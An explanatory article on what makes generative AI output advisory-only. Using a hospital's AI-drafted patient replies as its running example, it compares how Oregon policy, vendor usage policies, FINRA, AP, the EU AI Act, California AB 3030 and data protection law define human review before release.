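# Advisory-only AI outputs and human review before use in generative content tools

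## What makes an AI output advisory

An advisory-only output is AI-produced content that has no outside effect until a person with authority adopts it. The idea applies mostly to generative AI, software that composes new text, images or code from patterns in its training data. Hospitals, government offices and software teams use such tools to draft letters, records and programs, and many require someone to check the text before it reaches anyone outside. This arrangement is commonly called "human in the loop", which here means that the process cannot finish unless a person acts.

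### A reply to a patient

In the spring of 2024, a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, tried using AI to draft replies to patients' messages. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians in 14 specialties there for 16 weeks. When a patient writes through the hospital's electronic health record, the software combines the message with a fixed set of instructions and selected facts from the patient's chart, such as age, allergies, medication and upcoming appointments. GPT-4, a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text), then drafts a reply. The clinician sees the message and the draft, and starts from either the draft or a blank reply. The software has no option to send the draft immediately, and the hospital requires the clinician to review the reply before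 sending it.

In one exchange from the study, about a stool test after a norovirus infection, the clinician changed the draft's medical advice as well as its tone. According to the draft, the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks after the symptoms, and it would be best to send the sample after that. The clinician began the reply with some sympathy about the stomach flu, named the test (calprotectin, a marker of inflammation in the bowel), advised waiting four weeks, and explained what might follow if the value came back high.

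Heavy rewriting of this sort seems to be normal. The Groningen clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, and they kept more than a tenth of the suggested text in fewer than half of those. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such tools. In three live pilots among them, clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts, and in one pilot only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, likewise reports low use and a near-universal need for edits before sending. These figures show that clinicians can and do reject drafts, but they don't measure how many wrong statements got through, which takes a different kind of experiment.

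Four conditions make the Groningen draft advisory, and each one is easiest to see by imagining the clinic without it.

1. The draft has no outside effect by itself. If a clinician goes home with forty drafts unopened, no patient hears anything.
2. A named person has the authority and the means to reject it. The blank reply on the same screen supplies the means. Authority is a separate matter: an assistant who may press "send" but may not overrule the medical content has only half of what the condition asks for.
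3. Review comes before release. Review means checking a draft for errors, omissions and fitness for its purpose. Release is the moment at which content goes into external use, that is, when someone sends, publishes, files or acts on it so that it affects a person other than the tool's user.
4. That person answers for the result. If the advice about the stool sample is wrong, the patient can go back to a particular clinician, who cannot pass the question on to the software.

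Anyone can test the first condition by leaving the system alone and seeing whether anything happens. The third is much harder to observe because reading and judging happen in someone's head. An organisation can instead observe approval, the recorded act by which a named person accepts a specific version for release. A clinician can approve a reply after comparing it with the chart line by line or after glancing at the first sentence, and the record will look the same.

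### Oregon's documentation standard

On June 16, 2026, the US state of Oregon put into force AI rules that address this gap more explicitly than most. The state's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) binds most executive-branch agencies, but not private clinics. It covers both generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals and take actions with limited human intervention. An attached two-page standard, *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), sets out what counts as human review.

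The standard goes a little further on the first condition than the clinic example requires. It calls for accountability before "distribution or decision", so an official who refuses an application based on an AI summary has used the output even if none of the summary is distributed. The companion *Copilot General Usage Policy* (2026), which governs state employees' use of Microsoft's AI assistant, directs them to treat everything it generates as a rough draft. Both documents regulate what employees do, but neither requires software that would hold back a draft if an employee forgot the rules.

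For the second condition, agencies must write down what needs review, who may review it and who gives final approval. The reviewer's right to reject a text is mostly implicit. Review is complete when a responsible individual confirms that the facts are right, that the text suits its intended use and that they would vouch for it. So a person who cannot confirm this presumably has to withhold the text. The means of review get less attention. Oregon describes citations, traceable sources and explanations as features of an optimally designed system, which leaves open what a reviewer should do with a system that lacks them.

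For the third condition, Oregon's definition separates sufficient review from approval of release, which many policies treat as one. However, the standard then lets a single act serve as evidence of both. In many cases, agencies satisfy the human-in-the-loop control through approvals they already have, "such as sending or signing off a document", or closing a ticket, without a new logging system. They need a review log only where they consider it appropriate. The Copilot policy makes this inference explicit by stating that hitting "send" on an email that contains AI output "indicates" that the sender has reviewed it.

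Pressing "send" doesn't prove that a state employee reviewed an email, because they can send it without reading it. A rule can still treat sending as a declaration that review took place, and hold the sender to that declaration afterwards. There is a decent case for this approach, since state employees send an enormous number of routine emails, a second form for each would soon become a box to tick, and senders already answer for what they sign. Closing a ticket is even weaker evidence of review, since a ticket may close after the reply has gone out.

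The amount of checking the standard requires also varies. In its example of a low-risk internal use, the reviewer scans the output and verifies any names, dates, amounts, thresholds, policy citations and conclusions that would do harm if wrong. For repetitive work such as reading scanned forms by machine, checking a sample may be enough. That is sensible quality control, but no human looks at the forms outside the sample before they go into use. Although the batch as a whole has been reviewed, each of those forms fails the third condition.

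The fourth condition is that, before release, the reviewer should honestly be able to accept that "if this is wrong, it's on me". Higher-risk uses need more. For uses that affect people's rights or safety, the State of Oregon's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026) anticipates a list of risks and safeguards, a testing plan, and a plan for monitoring and incidents, although the state had not finished the specifications when it issued the document. Whether a court or a licensing board would accept any of these acts as human involvement is a separate legal question.

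### Disclaimers, monitoring, audits and paper rules

Several other safeguards have similar names, and organisations often present them as human oversight. They differ in what happens when the human does nothing.

A disclaimer leaves the checking to the reader. Oregon covers disclaimers in a separate attachment, the *User disclosure mechanism* (2026), which suggests labels such as "AI can make mistakes. Check citations to verify." Such a label does not correct a wrong dosage, and the patient who receives that dosage is probably the person least able to check it. The attachment also suggests a label saying that staff have reviewed an AI-assisted draft, but its value depends on the quality of the review.

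With monitoring, a person watches a system while it runs and steps in when something looks wrong, but the system keeps running in the meantime. A supervisor following a chatbot's conversations may well stop a bad one halfway, but the patient has already read the first half. Everyday usage of "human in the loop" blurs the difference between monitoring and review before use. The definition in Oregon's parent policy, for instance, covers a human who actively participates in the operation, supervision and decision-making of an automated system, but it doesn't require anything to wait for that person.

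An audit comes even later, after the AI has acted. In *Human intervention and review*, a help page from the software vendor Magical, Sam B. describes "supervised autonomy", in which an AI agent acts immediately and a human reviews its logged decisions within a set period. The page suggests this for scheduling, reordering supplies and prior authorisations (requests to a health insurer to approve a treatment in advance). Its test is whether catching a mistake within 24 hours would be fast enough. That is often fast enough for a stock order, but it could be too late for a message telling a patient to stop taking a blood thinner, because the patient may act on it that evening.

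The last neighbouring case is a written rule that nothing enforces. The State of Georgia's *Mitigating the Risks of Generative AI* tells users to have a human review both the inputs and outputs of an AI system, and prohibits deploying AI-generated code without human validation. It describes no mechanism that would stop a programmer from deploying the code anyway. A team that follows the rule faithfully may meet all four conditions, but its drafts stay drafts only because everybody remembers the rule. In Groningen, the health record itself blocked immediate sending. This is a simple form of release control, a software rule that prevents release until the system has recorded an approval. Full versions tie the approval to a named person and an exact text.

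### Levels of automation

Engineers were classifying arrangements like these long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of AI agents, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) turned the scale into a general tool for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far.

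Four of the ten levels matter here. At level 4, the computer suggests one course of action and the human decides whether to carry it out. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7, it acts and then informs the human.

Output is advisory-only up to level 5. A clinician who reads a suggestion and types her own reply is working at level 4, and one who presses a button to release the suggested text is working at level 5. The difference matters little for the definition, because in both cases nothing is sent unless the clinician acts. At level 6, a lack of response counts as consent rather than refusal. The vendor's supervised autonomy is around level 7.

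Parasuraman and colleagues also separate four functions that a machine can take over to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A drafting tool in a clinic automates much of the first three. It picks facts from the chart, relates them to the question and chooses an answer, and leaves only the final step to a person. The clinician decides whether to send the text, but the software has already selected its facts and emphasis, so it would be misleading to call the whole arrangement "low automation" just because a human presses the button.

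The limit on the final step also doesn't follow from what the software can do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. A better model may give a hospital a reason to relax the rule, but the hospital still has to decide to do so.

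### Four borderline cases

The clinic is an easy case because the software and the hospital's rule support the same answer. The table shows how the conditions apply to four less obvious arrangements.

| Case | No outside effect by itself | A named person can reject it | Review before release | That person answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email goes out after ten minutes unless someone stops it | No | For ten minutes | Not assured | Only by assignment |
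| A manager acts on an internal summary without reading the source | Yes | Yes, with access to the source | No | Yes |
| An author copies text from a chat window into a public report | Yes | Depends on who may publish | Depends on the author | Yes, if the author or an editor signs |
| An agent asks permission before an action | Yes, for actions it asks about | Yes, if a person gets the request | Only if the request shows the action in full | Only by assignment |

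The ten-minute email is a pure example of level 6. Suppose the clinic's software drafts a reply, alerts the clinician and starts a countdown. If she is free, she may read the draft carefully and stop it, which works as well as ordinary review. If she spends those ten minutes with a patient, the message goes out unread. The clinic can still declare her responsible, but she would be answering for a text she never accepted. A longer window would make her less likely to miss the alert, but if she did miss it, the message would still go out unread. The similar "undo" delay in ordinary email programs is harmless because the countdown starts after the sender has approved the message.

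External use includes acting on content in a way that affects someone else, so it can include the manager's summary even though the summary never leaves the organisation. If the summary condenses a complaint file and the manager disciplines an employee because of it, the summary is released when the manager makes that decision. The manager has the authority to reject the summary and will answer for the decision, but has not reviewed the summary, because reading it alone does not reveal what it leaves out. A reader can sometimes spot a false statement because it sounds odd, but only the source, or a manager who already knows the file well, can supply a missing fact. Two Oregon rules cover this case. The documentation standard applies to decisions, and the State of Oregon's *Artificial Intelligence* page tells employees that AI output must not be the sole basis for official decisions or statements.

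Copying from a chat window is probably the most common of the four. The text affects nobody until someone copies it, so the first condition holds almost by default. What happens next depends on that person and on the publishing process. Once pasted into a report, the text looks like the paragraphs around it, so an editor who would have checked an AI draft closely may pass it as a colleague's work. No record connects the approved version with the text that the model produced. In Oregon's offices, the Copilot policy makes the employee who uses or distributes the material responsible for its content, which satisfies the fourth condition but leaves the third to the employee's diligence. The output can be advisory here, but only the author can know whether it is.

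An agent that asks permission is the model case of level 5 when it proposes a single, fully described action. For example, an agent in the clinic might propose to move an appointment and show the patient's name, the old and new times, and the message it will send. This meets the four conditions if the clerk may refuse and is responsible for the schedule. If the request reads only "Update calendar?", the clerk can approve it but has no details to review.

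Whether an agent's output is advisory also depends on which actions require a request for approval. At the lowest level of Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent may suggest actions but executes none until the user approves. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* summarises the fourth of their five levels as one where the agent turns to the user only in specified risk scenarios that need approval. Its other actions take effect without anyone's approval. For example, an agent that looks something up on an outside website may disclose a patient's details before it reaches the step at which it is supposed to ask. Such an agent is advisory for only some of its actions. In Feng and colleagues' framework, a "user" can also be another AI agent, which makes sense for describing systems of many agents. However, approval from a second agent does not meet the second condition, which requires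 a person.

### Why fluent text can be false

This effort is necessary because bad drafts often look like good ones. A language model builds its text piece by piece, predicting what is likely to come next from the words so far and the patterns in its training data. This favours sentences that sound like a competent reply, as both true and false sentences often do. For example, "your potassium was normal" is an ordinary thing for a doctor to write, so a model may write it even if the chart contains no potassium result. The Government of British Columbia's *How to review generative AI outputs* gives its employees a similar explanation, and warns that a tool may also supply links that lead nowhere or to unrelated material.

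Fabricated content is a statement, quotation or reference that the model has produced without any basis in the facts or the supplied sources. People in the field usually call this "hallucination", which Oregon defines more broadly as erroneous or false content that a large language model presents with confidence. Giving the model the relevant documents reduces fabrication, but it can still omit important facts, which is harder to notice. For example, a model that works from selected parts of a chart may write a paragraph that contains no errors but leaves out the most important fact.

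*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, describes a test in which AI rewrote hospital discharge papers in simpler language. The new versions were easier to read, but clinicians found factual inaccuracies, omissions and errors that could affect safety. In a simulated oncology study that Hu and colleagues summarise, about 7% of the AI drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. That study used GPT-4, and newer systems write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from the standard tool in the health record averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while replies from two systems that the institution ran itself, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians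 also expected those replies to take less effort to edit. But the comparison did not establish clinical safety, and reviewers won't necessarily notice a remaining mistake in a draft they like better.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it. It differs from sending a draft unread, because it can affect clinicians who do review the draft. For example, a clinician might see a different dose in the chart and wrongly assume that the software picked up a more recent entry. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described overreliance on automation in general as a form of misuse that can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. They listed workload and the automation's reliability among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. Both factors apply in the clinic. The hospital wanted drafts because the inbox is full, and after forty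 good drafts in a row the clinician has little reason to expect a problem with the next.

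## What laws, contracts and professional rules accept as review

Whether a clinician's click counts as review depends partly on why a rule mentions review. Some rules require review before certain content goes out. Others excuse an organisation from a different duty, such as labelling AI text, if a person has reviewed the text. Data protection law uses human involvement to distinguish advice from automated decisions, which give the people they affect additional rights. A clinic that answers patients' messages can come under several of these rules at once, and one rule may waive a duty that another imposes.

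### Rules that require review

Companies that provide language models set conditions on their use, which customers accept by contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers the Claude models, sets review requirements for "high-risk AI recommendations" in eleven areas, including medicine, law, credit and employment. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" such a recommendation before anyone delivers it to a person who might rely on it or uses it to implement a decision. The reviewer needs enough training or experience to evaluate the output, a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity, and the authority to change the recommendation. The reviewer also remains responsible for the recommendation's accuracy. These requirements are similar to the four conditions for an advisory-only output, but they also require competence.

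In medicine, the requirement covers diagnosis, changes to treatment, and the interpretation of a patient's symptoms or test results for purposes such as triage. It doesn't cover general information about a disease or explanations of a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given. A clinic's inbox can therefore hold some drafts that need review under the policy and some that don't. The clinic may not be able to tell them apart until someone reads them, because a patient who writes to move an appointment may also mention chest pain. Reviewing every draft is probably simpler than sorting them.

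Anthropic also exempts internal drafts, summaries and analysis that aren't the final recommendation. A clinician can therefore read an AI summary of a chart and write her own advice, although the summary may have influenced it. Where the law allows, an insurer can also pay a claim, or approve care that a clinician has ordered, without human review. Partial approvals still need review. The requirement mainly protects individuals from bad advice and wrongful refusals, and leaves insurers responsible for limiting their own financial losses.

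An early Anthropic policy required a qualified professional to review content before it reached a business's consumers. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* later limited the requirements for high-risk uses to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. The current text, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to November 12, 2026, applies to anyone who makes a high-risk recommendation with the company's products. An employer who uses Claude to rank job applicants must therefore have someone review the ranking, even if no applicant sees it.

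OpenAI's terms are looser. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective November 20, 2026, prohibit automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas such as medicine "without human review". These actions include decisions, transactions and submissions that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. The policy doesn't define review or describe the reviewer. A separate clause forbids customers from building tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement". That could mean a doctor who checks every answer, or one who helped write the tool's instructions and looks at a sample of answers each month.

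OpenAI's older wording was stricter. It barred customers from providing tailored medical advice without "review by a qualified professional" and disclosure, according to a forum post, *API usage policy*, in which a developer building a medical app quoted it. By late 2025 the policy already used the phrase "appropriate involvement", according to *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a note from the law firm Baker Donelson. OpenAI's *Business terms* make customers solely responsible for evaluating the output, with human review "as appropriate".

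This vagueness has a reasonable defence, since a company whose customers include hospitals, banks and schools can hardly specify proper review for each of them, and OpenAI states that its rules don't replace professional duties. But a clinic can't learn from the policy how carefully to read a draft. The patient can't rely much on either company's policy, because although the vendor can suspend a careless customer, the patient is not a party to the contract.

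The securities industry requires a dated approval rather than a description of the review. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation that oversees US brokerage firms. Its rule *2210. Communications with the Public* requires a registered principal, a supervisor with the appropriate qualification, to approve each retail communication before the firm uses it. A retail communication is written material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The firm must keep a copy and record the dates of use, the principal's name, the date of approval and the source of any statistical table or chart.

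Material for 25 or fewer investors counts as correspondence, which the firm must supervise but doesn't have to approve item by item. The approval requirement also doesn't apply to posts in interactive online forums, or to material that neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products. A firm may reuse another firm's material without a new approval if FINRA has already found that it appears consistent with the standards and the firm hasn't materially altered it.

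The rule doesn't describe how the principal should read the material, so a principal who approves a leaflet without reading it still leaves a complete record. Separate content standards apply whether or not anyone approves the material. Every communication must be fair and balanced, and the firm may not omit a fact if the omission would mislead.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) gives a rare figure on how often approved material fails to meet those standards. From 2023 to 2025, the regulator received 1,315 filings of fund advertisements with self-published performance rankings or comparisons, and 176 (13%) did not comply. Because a principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, those 176 had presumably been approved. FINRA considers the rate relatively low, but it is high for texts that a qualified supervisor had already passed. The figure is not specific to AI drafts,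 and rankings may be harder to get right than most material.

The notice mainly proposes ending the blanket approval requirement. Each firm would write procedures that determine which categories of retail communication need advance approval, based on factors such as the product's complexity, the qualifications of whoever prepared the text, and how the firm distributes it. A firm that did not review everything before first use would have to train its staff, monitor what they send, follow up on problems and keep evidence that it had done so. FINRA cites social media and the potential speed and volume of AI-generated material among its reasons. Some commenters also told FINRA that principal approval fits badly with extensive use of AI to review or approve communications.

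The proposal would let firms monitor some AI text after release instead of reviewing it beforehand. The argument for this change is that a principal who has to approve two thousand AI-written variants will stop reading them, so she should concentrate on the risky ones. The argument against it is that the firm chose to produce that many and could produce fewer. FINRA's content standards and the firm's responsibility for meeting them would not change. The comment period closed on September 11, 2026, and the approval requirement applies until FINRA formally replaces it.

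The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, issued its first AI standards in August 2023. Poynter (2023) reported that staff could experiment with ChatGPT but not use it to create publishable content, and had to treat any output as "unvetted source material". AP has since allowed more uses. Its *Updates to generative AI standards* describes a model that suggests headlines, which an editor reviews and changes as necessary before publication. The July 2026 revision permits early-stage research, translation, transcription and summaries, and requires a journalist to review all AI outputs, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), which summarises another outlet's report. AP still doesn't accept AI as a substitute for fact-checking or verifying sources.

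"Unvetted source material" is a useful description of AI output because it shows what review should involve. A reporter checks an anonymous tip by calling someone or finding the document, not by rereading the tip to see whether it sounds right. A clinician who took the same approach would check a sentence about potassium against the patient's chart before approving it, rather than just reading the draft.

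### Review that removes another duty

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, which applies from August 2, 2026, requires organisations to disclose that a text is AI-generated or AI-manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for the publication. A carefully checked article on an anonymous website still needs the disclosure because nobody holds editorial responsibility for it.

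A reply to one patient is not published to inform the public, so Article 50(4) doesn't apply to it. A page on the hospital's website about preventing norovirus would normally be covered. The hospital must then either label the page or have it reviewed and take responsibility for it.

The statute doesn't define human review, but the European Commission interpreted the term in July 2026 in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026), an article in the trade publication PPC Land, reports that under the guidelines a person with relevant expertise must deliberately examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spell-check or a cursory approval doesn't qualify. If someone uses AI to modify the text after sign-off, the exception no longer applies. *EU AI Act update*, a summary by the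 law firm Stephenson Harwood, limits this to material changes, which seems sensible, since otherwise even an automatic punctuation fix would require a new review. But articles that a publishing system shortens or translates by machine after approval would probably need a second review.

These guidelines don't bind the courts, but they will influence the authorities that enforce the Act. A breach of Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

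The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, sets out how signatories can show that they review content. Media companies that already work under editorial standards may rely on their existing procedures. Every other signatory needs a written policy that gives the name, role and public contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and outlines the measures and staff used for review before publication. Signatories do not have to document individual reviews. This is almost the reverse of FINRA's rule, under which the firm records every approval but the regulator learns little about how the principal reached it. Signing the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, so an authority can still ask whether the review described in the policy takes place.

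California has a comparable exemption for the kind of message in the running example. A state law known as AB 3030, in force since January 1, 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. Each message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it, and instructions for reaching a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law does not cover appointment scheduling, billing or other administrative matters.

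If the Groningen hospital were in California, AB 3030 would let its clinicians send their edited replies without a disclaimer. The statute usefully mentions reading separately from review, so a provider who approves an unread draft clearly doesn't meet it. Review by a receptionist doesn't meet it either, however experienced she is, because she isn't a licensed provider. But AB 3030 doesn't describe what the provider should check or require a record of the review.

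The contract with the model's vendor may still require the AI notice that California's AB 3030 waives after human review. Anthropic requires users to tell people clearly that AI helped to produce a high-risk recommendation, even if a qualified person has reviewed it. If a California clinic used Claude to draft treatment advice, had a doctor read it and then dropped the notice, it could comply with AB 3030 but breach its contract.

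### Review that separates advice from an automated decision

In data protection law, whether a decision counts as automated depends on human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, normally come with a right to obtain human intervention afterwards. An organisation that involves a person before the decision is made may avoid the article entirely, depending largely on what that person does.

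The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and an explanation of her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and its business partners made the decisions. The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument on December 7, 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

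The court wanted to close a gap in applicants' access to an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA knew, but it wouldn't have to explain the score because it wouldn't have made a decision. The German court that referred the case had also found that the bank almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

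So a vendor can't settle the matter by calling its output advisory. Suppose the clinic's software grades referrals as urgent or routine and a clerk confirms each grade. If the clerk confirms nearly all of them, the grade may legally be the decision. But the court gave no percentage, and a high rate of agreement is ambiguous evidence, because a conscientious clerk with an accurate system would also agree with it most of the time. Distinguishing that clerk from one who never looks would require finding out what each does when the grade is wrong.

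California's privacy regulations describe the human's task in more detail. They took effect on January 1, 2026, and businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the rules on it. Significant decisions include those about loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. A business escapes these rules only if a human reviewer does all of the following:

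- knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If the reviewer falls short on any of these points, the technology legally counts as having substantially replaced the human. The business then has to notify people beforehand, explain the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The second point is the hardest to meet, because a reviewer can't look only at the output when the file contains other relevant facts. The underlying privacy statute excludes much of the medical information that health privacy laws already protect, so these regulations may matter more for a clinic's hiring than for its patient messages.

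Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Its provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Act permits solely automated decisions more widely than EU law does, with safeguards, but keeps tighter limits on significant decisions that use health data, so a clinic has more reason than a shop to ensure that its reviewers are meaningfully involved.

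Before Parliament changed the law, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, warned in its *Guidance on AI and data protection* against reviewers who routinely apply a system's recommendation. It said reviewers should weigh the recommendation, consider the input data and other relevant factors, and have both the authority and the competence to go against it. They need both because a reviewer without competence never has grounds to overrule the system, and competence is of little use to a junior doctor who would have to justify every disagreement to a superior.

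Under the EU's AI Act, human involvement can also affect whether a system counts as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that normally do, such as certain systems for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from that category if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision, and fits one of four descriptions. For instance, it may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, or prepare for an assessment. A promise that a person will approve the output is not one of the four. A provider would struggle to defend calling a drafting tool preparatory if the reviewer usually adopts the draft. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

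For systems that stay in the category, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Neither article generally requires a person to approve each output, so having a person monitor the system while it runs may be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

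These high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026). Article 50(4) kept its original date. A hospital can therefore be fined over an unlabelled web page more than a year before the Act's oversight requirements apply to high-risk triage software.

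### The tests side by side

The table shows what each rule requires of the reviewer and the record. "Not specified" means the rule does not address the point, although professional duties or other laws may cover it.

| Rule | Who reviews | What they must know | Authority they need | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy | A qualified person, with a licence if the law requires one | Enough about the field to evaluate the output | To change the recommendation | Not specified |
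| OpenAI's usage policies | A human; a licensed professional for licensed advice | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| FINRA Rule 2210 | A registered principal | What the principal's qualification covers | To approve the communication | Copy, approver's name, date, sources of charts |
| Associated Press standards | A journalist | The agency's sourcing standards | Editorial judgement | Not specified |
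| AI Act, Article 50(4), with guidelines and code | A person with relevant expertise | The subject, well enough to check facts | Someone must hold editorial responsibility | Responsible person and review process, but no log of each review |
| California AB 3030 | A licensed or certified health care provider | Not specified beyond the licence or certificate | Not specified | Not specified |
| GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | Someone at the organisation that decides | Not specified | Enough not to "draw strongly" on the output | Not specified |
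| California privacy regulations | A human reviewer | How to interpret and use the output | To make or change the decision | Not specified in the test |
| UK law and regulator's guidance | A person meaningfully involved in the decision | How to weigh the output against other factors | To go against the recommendation | Not specified in the statute |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People whom the user organisation assigns | The system's limits and the risk of automation bias | To disregard or override the output | System logs, normally for at least six months |

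The last column has the fewest entries. Only FINRA requires a named approval for each text, and it is proposing to relax that requirement. The rules that describe review most fully, such as California's privacy regulations, focus on the reviewer's reasoning. A log can at least record which draft was open, for how long, and what the reviewer changed.

### A draft approved after four seconds

Suppose a 120-word draft contains an instruction for a patient to halve the dose of a blood pressure tablet, and a log shows that a clinician opened the draft and sent it unchanged four seconds later. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, she had time to read 16 words.

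Under AB 3030, the clinic should have included the disclaimer and the contact instructions because the clinician, though licensed, hadn't read or reviewed the message. Anthropic's policy clearly applies because the draft changes a dose, and four seconds falls short of the "meaningful" review it calls for. OpenAI's policy is harder to apply. Sending the advice could well be a high-stakes action, and a human did something before it went out, but a glance hardly counts as "review". In Oregon's state offices, pressing "send" would indicate that the sender had reviewed the text, regardless of what the log recorded.

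If the clinician were a principal at a brokerage firm approving an advertisement, the firm would have every record of the approval that Rule 2210 requires: the approver's name, the date and a copy of the advertisement. The advertisement might still violate the content standards, and a regulator who saw the log could question the firm's supervision. If the text were a public web page on blood pressure, it would need a label, because the Commission's guidelines don't accept cursory approval, such as one given in four seconds, as review.

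Data protection law mostly wouldn't apply to the message about the tablet, because medical advice that the patient is free to ignore is not obviously a "decision" about her. That changes if the draft refuses her a place in a treatment programme. The clinician couldn't have weighed the refusal against the chart in four seconds, so the clinician's involvement would hardly be meaningful under the British test. California's test would give the same result wherever it applied. An EU court would probably consider how strongly the clinic relies on the software's refusals in general, not only the single click.

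The clinician might instead have seen the patient an hour earlier, decided on the lower dose herself and written it in the chart. Four seconds would then be enough to read an eight-word draft confirming the dose and compare it with the decision she remembers. She would arguably have satisfied every test that applies to the draft. None of these rules sets a minimum time, which seems right because a fixed minimum would slow down easy cases and teach people to leave difficult drafts open while they did something else. A short reading time is good evidence against a claim of review when the text is long and the reviewer doesn't know the case, but it is much weaker evidence when she already knows the answer.

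### The incentive to claim review

Article 50(4) and AB 3030 both give organisations an incentive to say that they review their texts, because they can then drop the label or the disclaimer. Making the claim without doing the review saves staff time. A busy clinic could let its reading time per text fall from two minutes to four seconds and keep the exemption without patients noticing. Those patients would be worse off than patients who received a disclaimer, because they would have lost both the check and the warning that might have made them cautious. The code of practice arguably makes this easier, since it doesn't require records of individual reviews.

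Defenders of the European exemption can point to its requirement of editorial responsibility. PPC Land describes the exemption as shifting a publisher's exposure rather than removing it. A publisher that omits the label vouches for the text, so a false article can drive away readers, force an embarrassing correction or lead to a lawsuit. The publisher therefore has its own reasons to check the facts, and the state doesn't need to supervise its editors' review.

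This reply works best for a newspaper with a reputation to lose and many readers who will notice a mistake. It also has some force for obscure websites, because publishing a responsible person's contact details exposes them to complaints they could previously avoid. But an established hospital answers for what it publishes with or without a label, so claiming the exemption adds little to its exposure. A private message to a patient has only one reader, and if the advice about her tablets is wrong, she may blame the illness. AB 3030 allows the message to omit anything that would suggest a different explanation.

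Requiring a record of every review would help somewhat, but FINRA has required one for years, and the 176 deficient advertisements presumably all had an approval on file. The European code requires signatories to outline the staff they allocate to review, which allows a cruder check that may work better. An authority could compare the staff with the amount published, without needing a log. If a website publishes 400 AI-written articles a day and lists two editors who each work eight hours, they have at most 2.4 minutes per article, which is hardly enough to check the facts.

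Anthropic requires disclosure even after a qualified person has reviewed the recommendation, so a clinic can't avoid it by claiming a review took place. But patients can't tell a reviewed message from an unreviewed one unless the notice also mentions the review, and they may stop noticing a sentence that appears under every reply. Newspaper readers can probably do without the notice. Keeping it seems safer for medical advice, because patients are badly placed to spot an error and may never trace the harm back to it.

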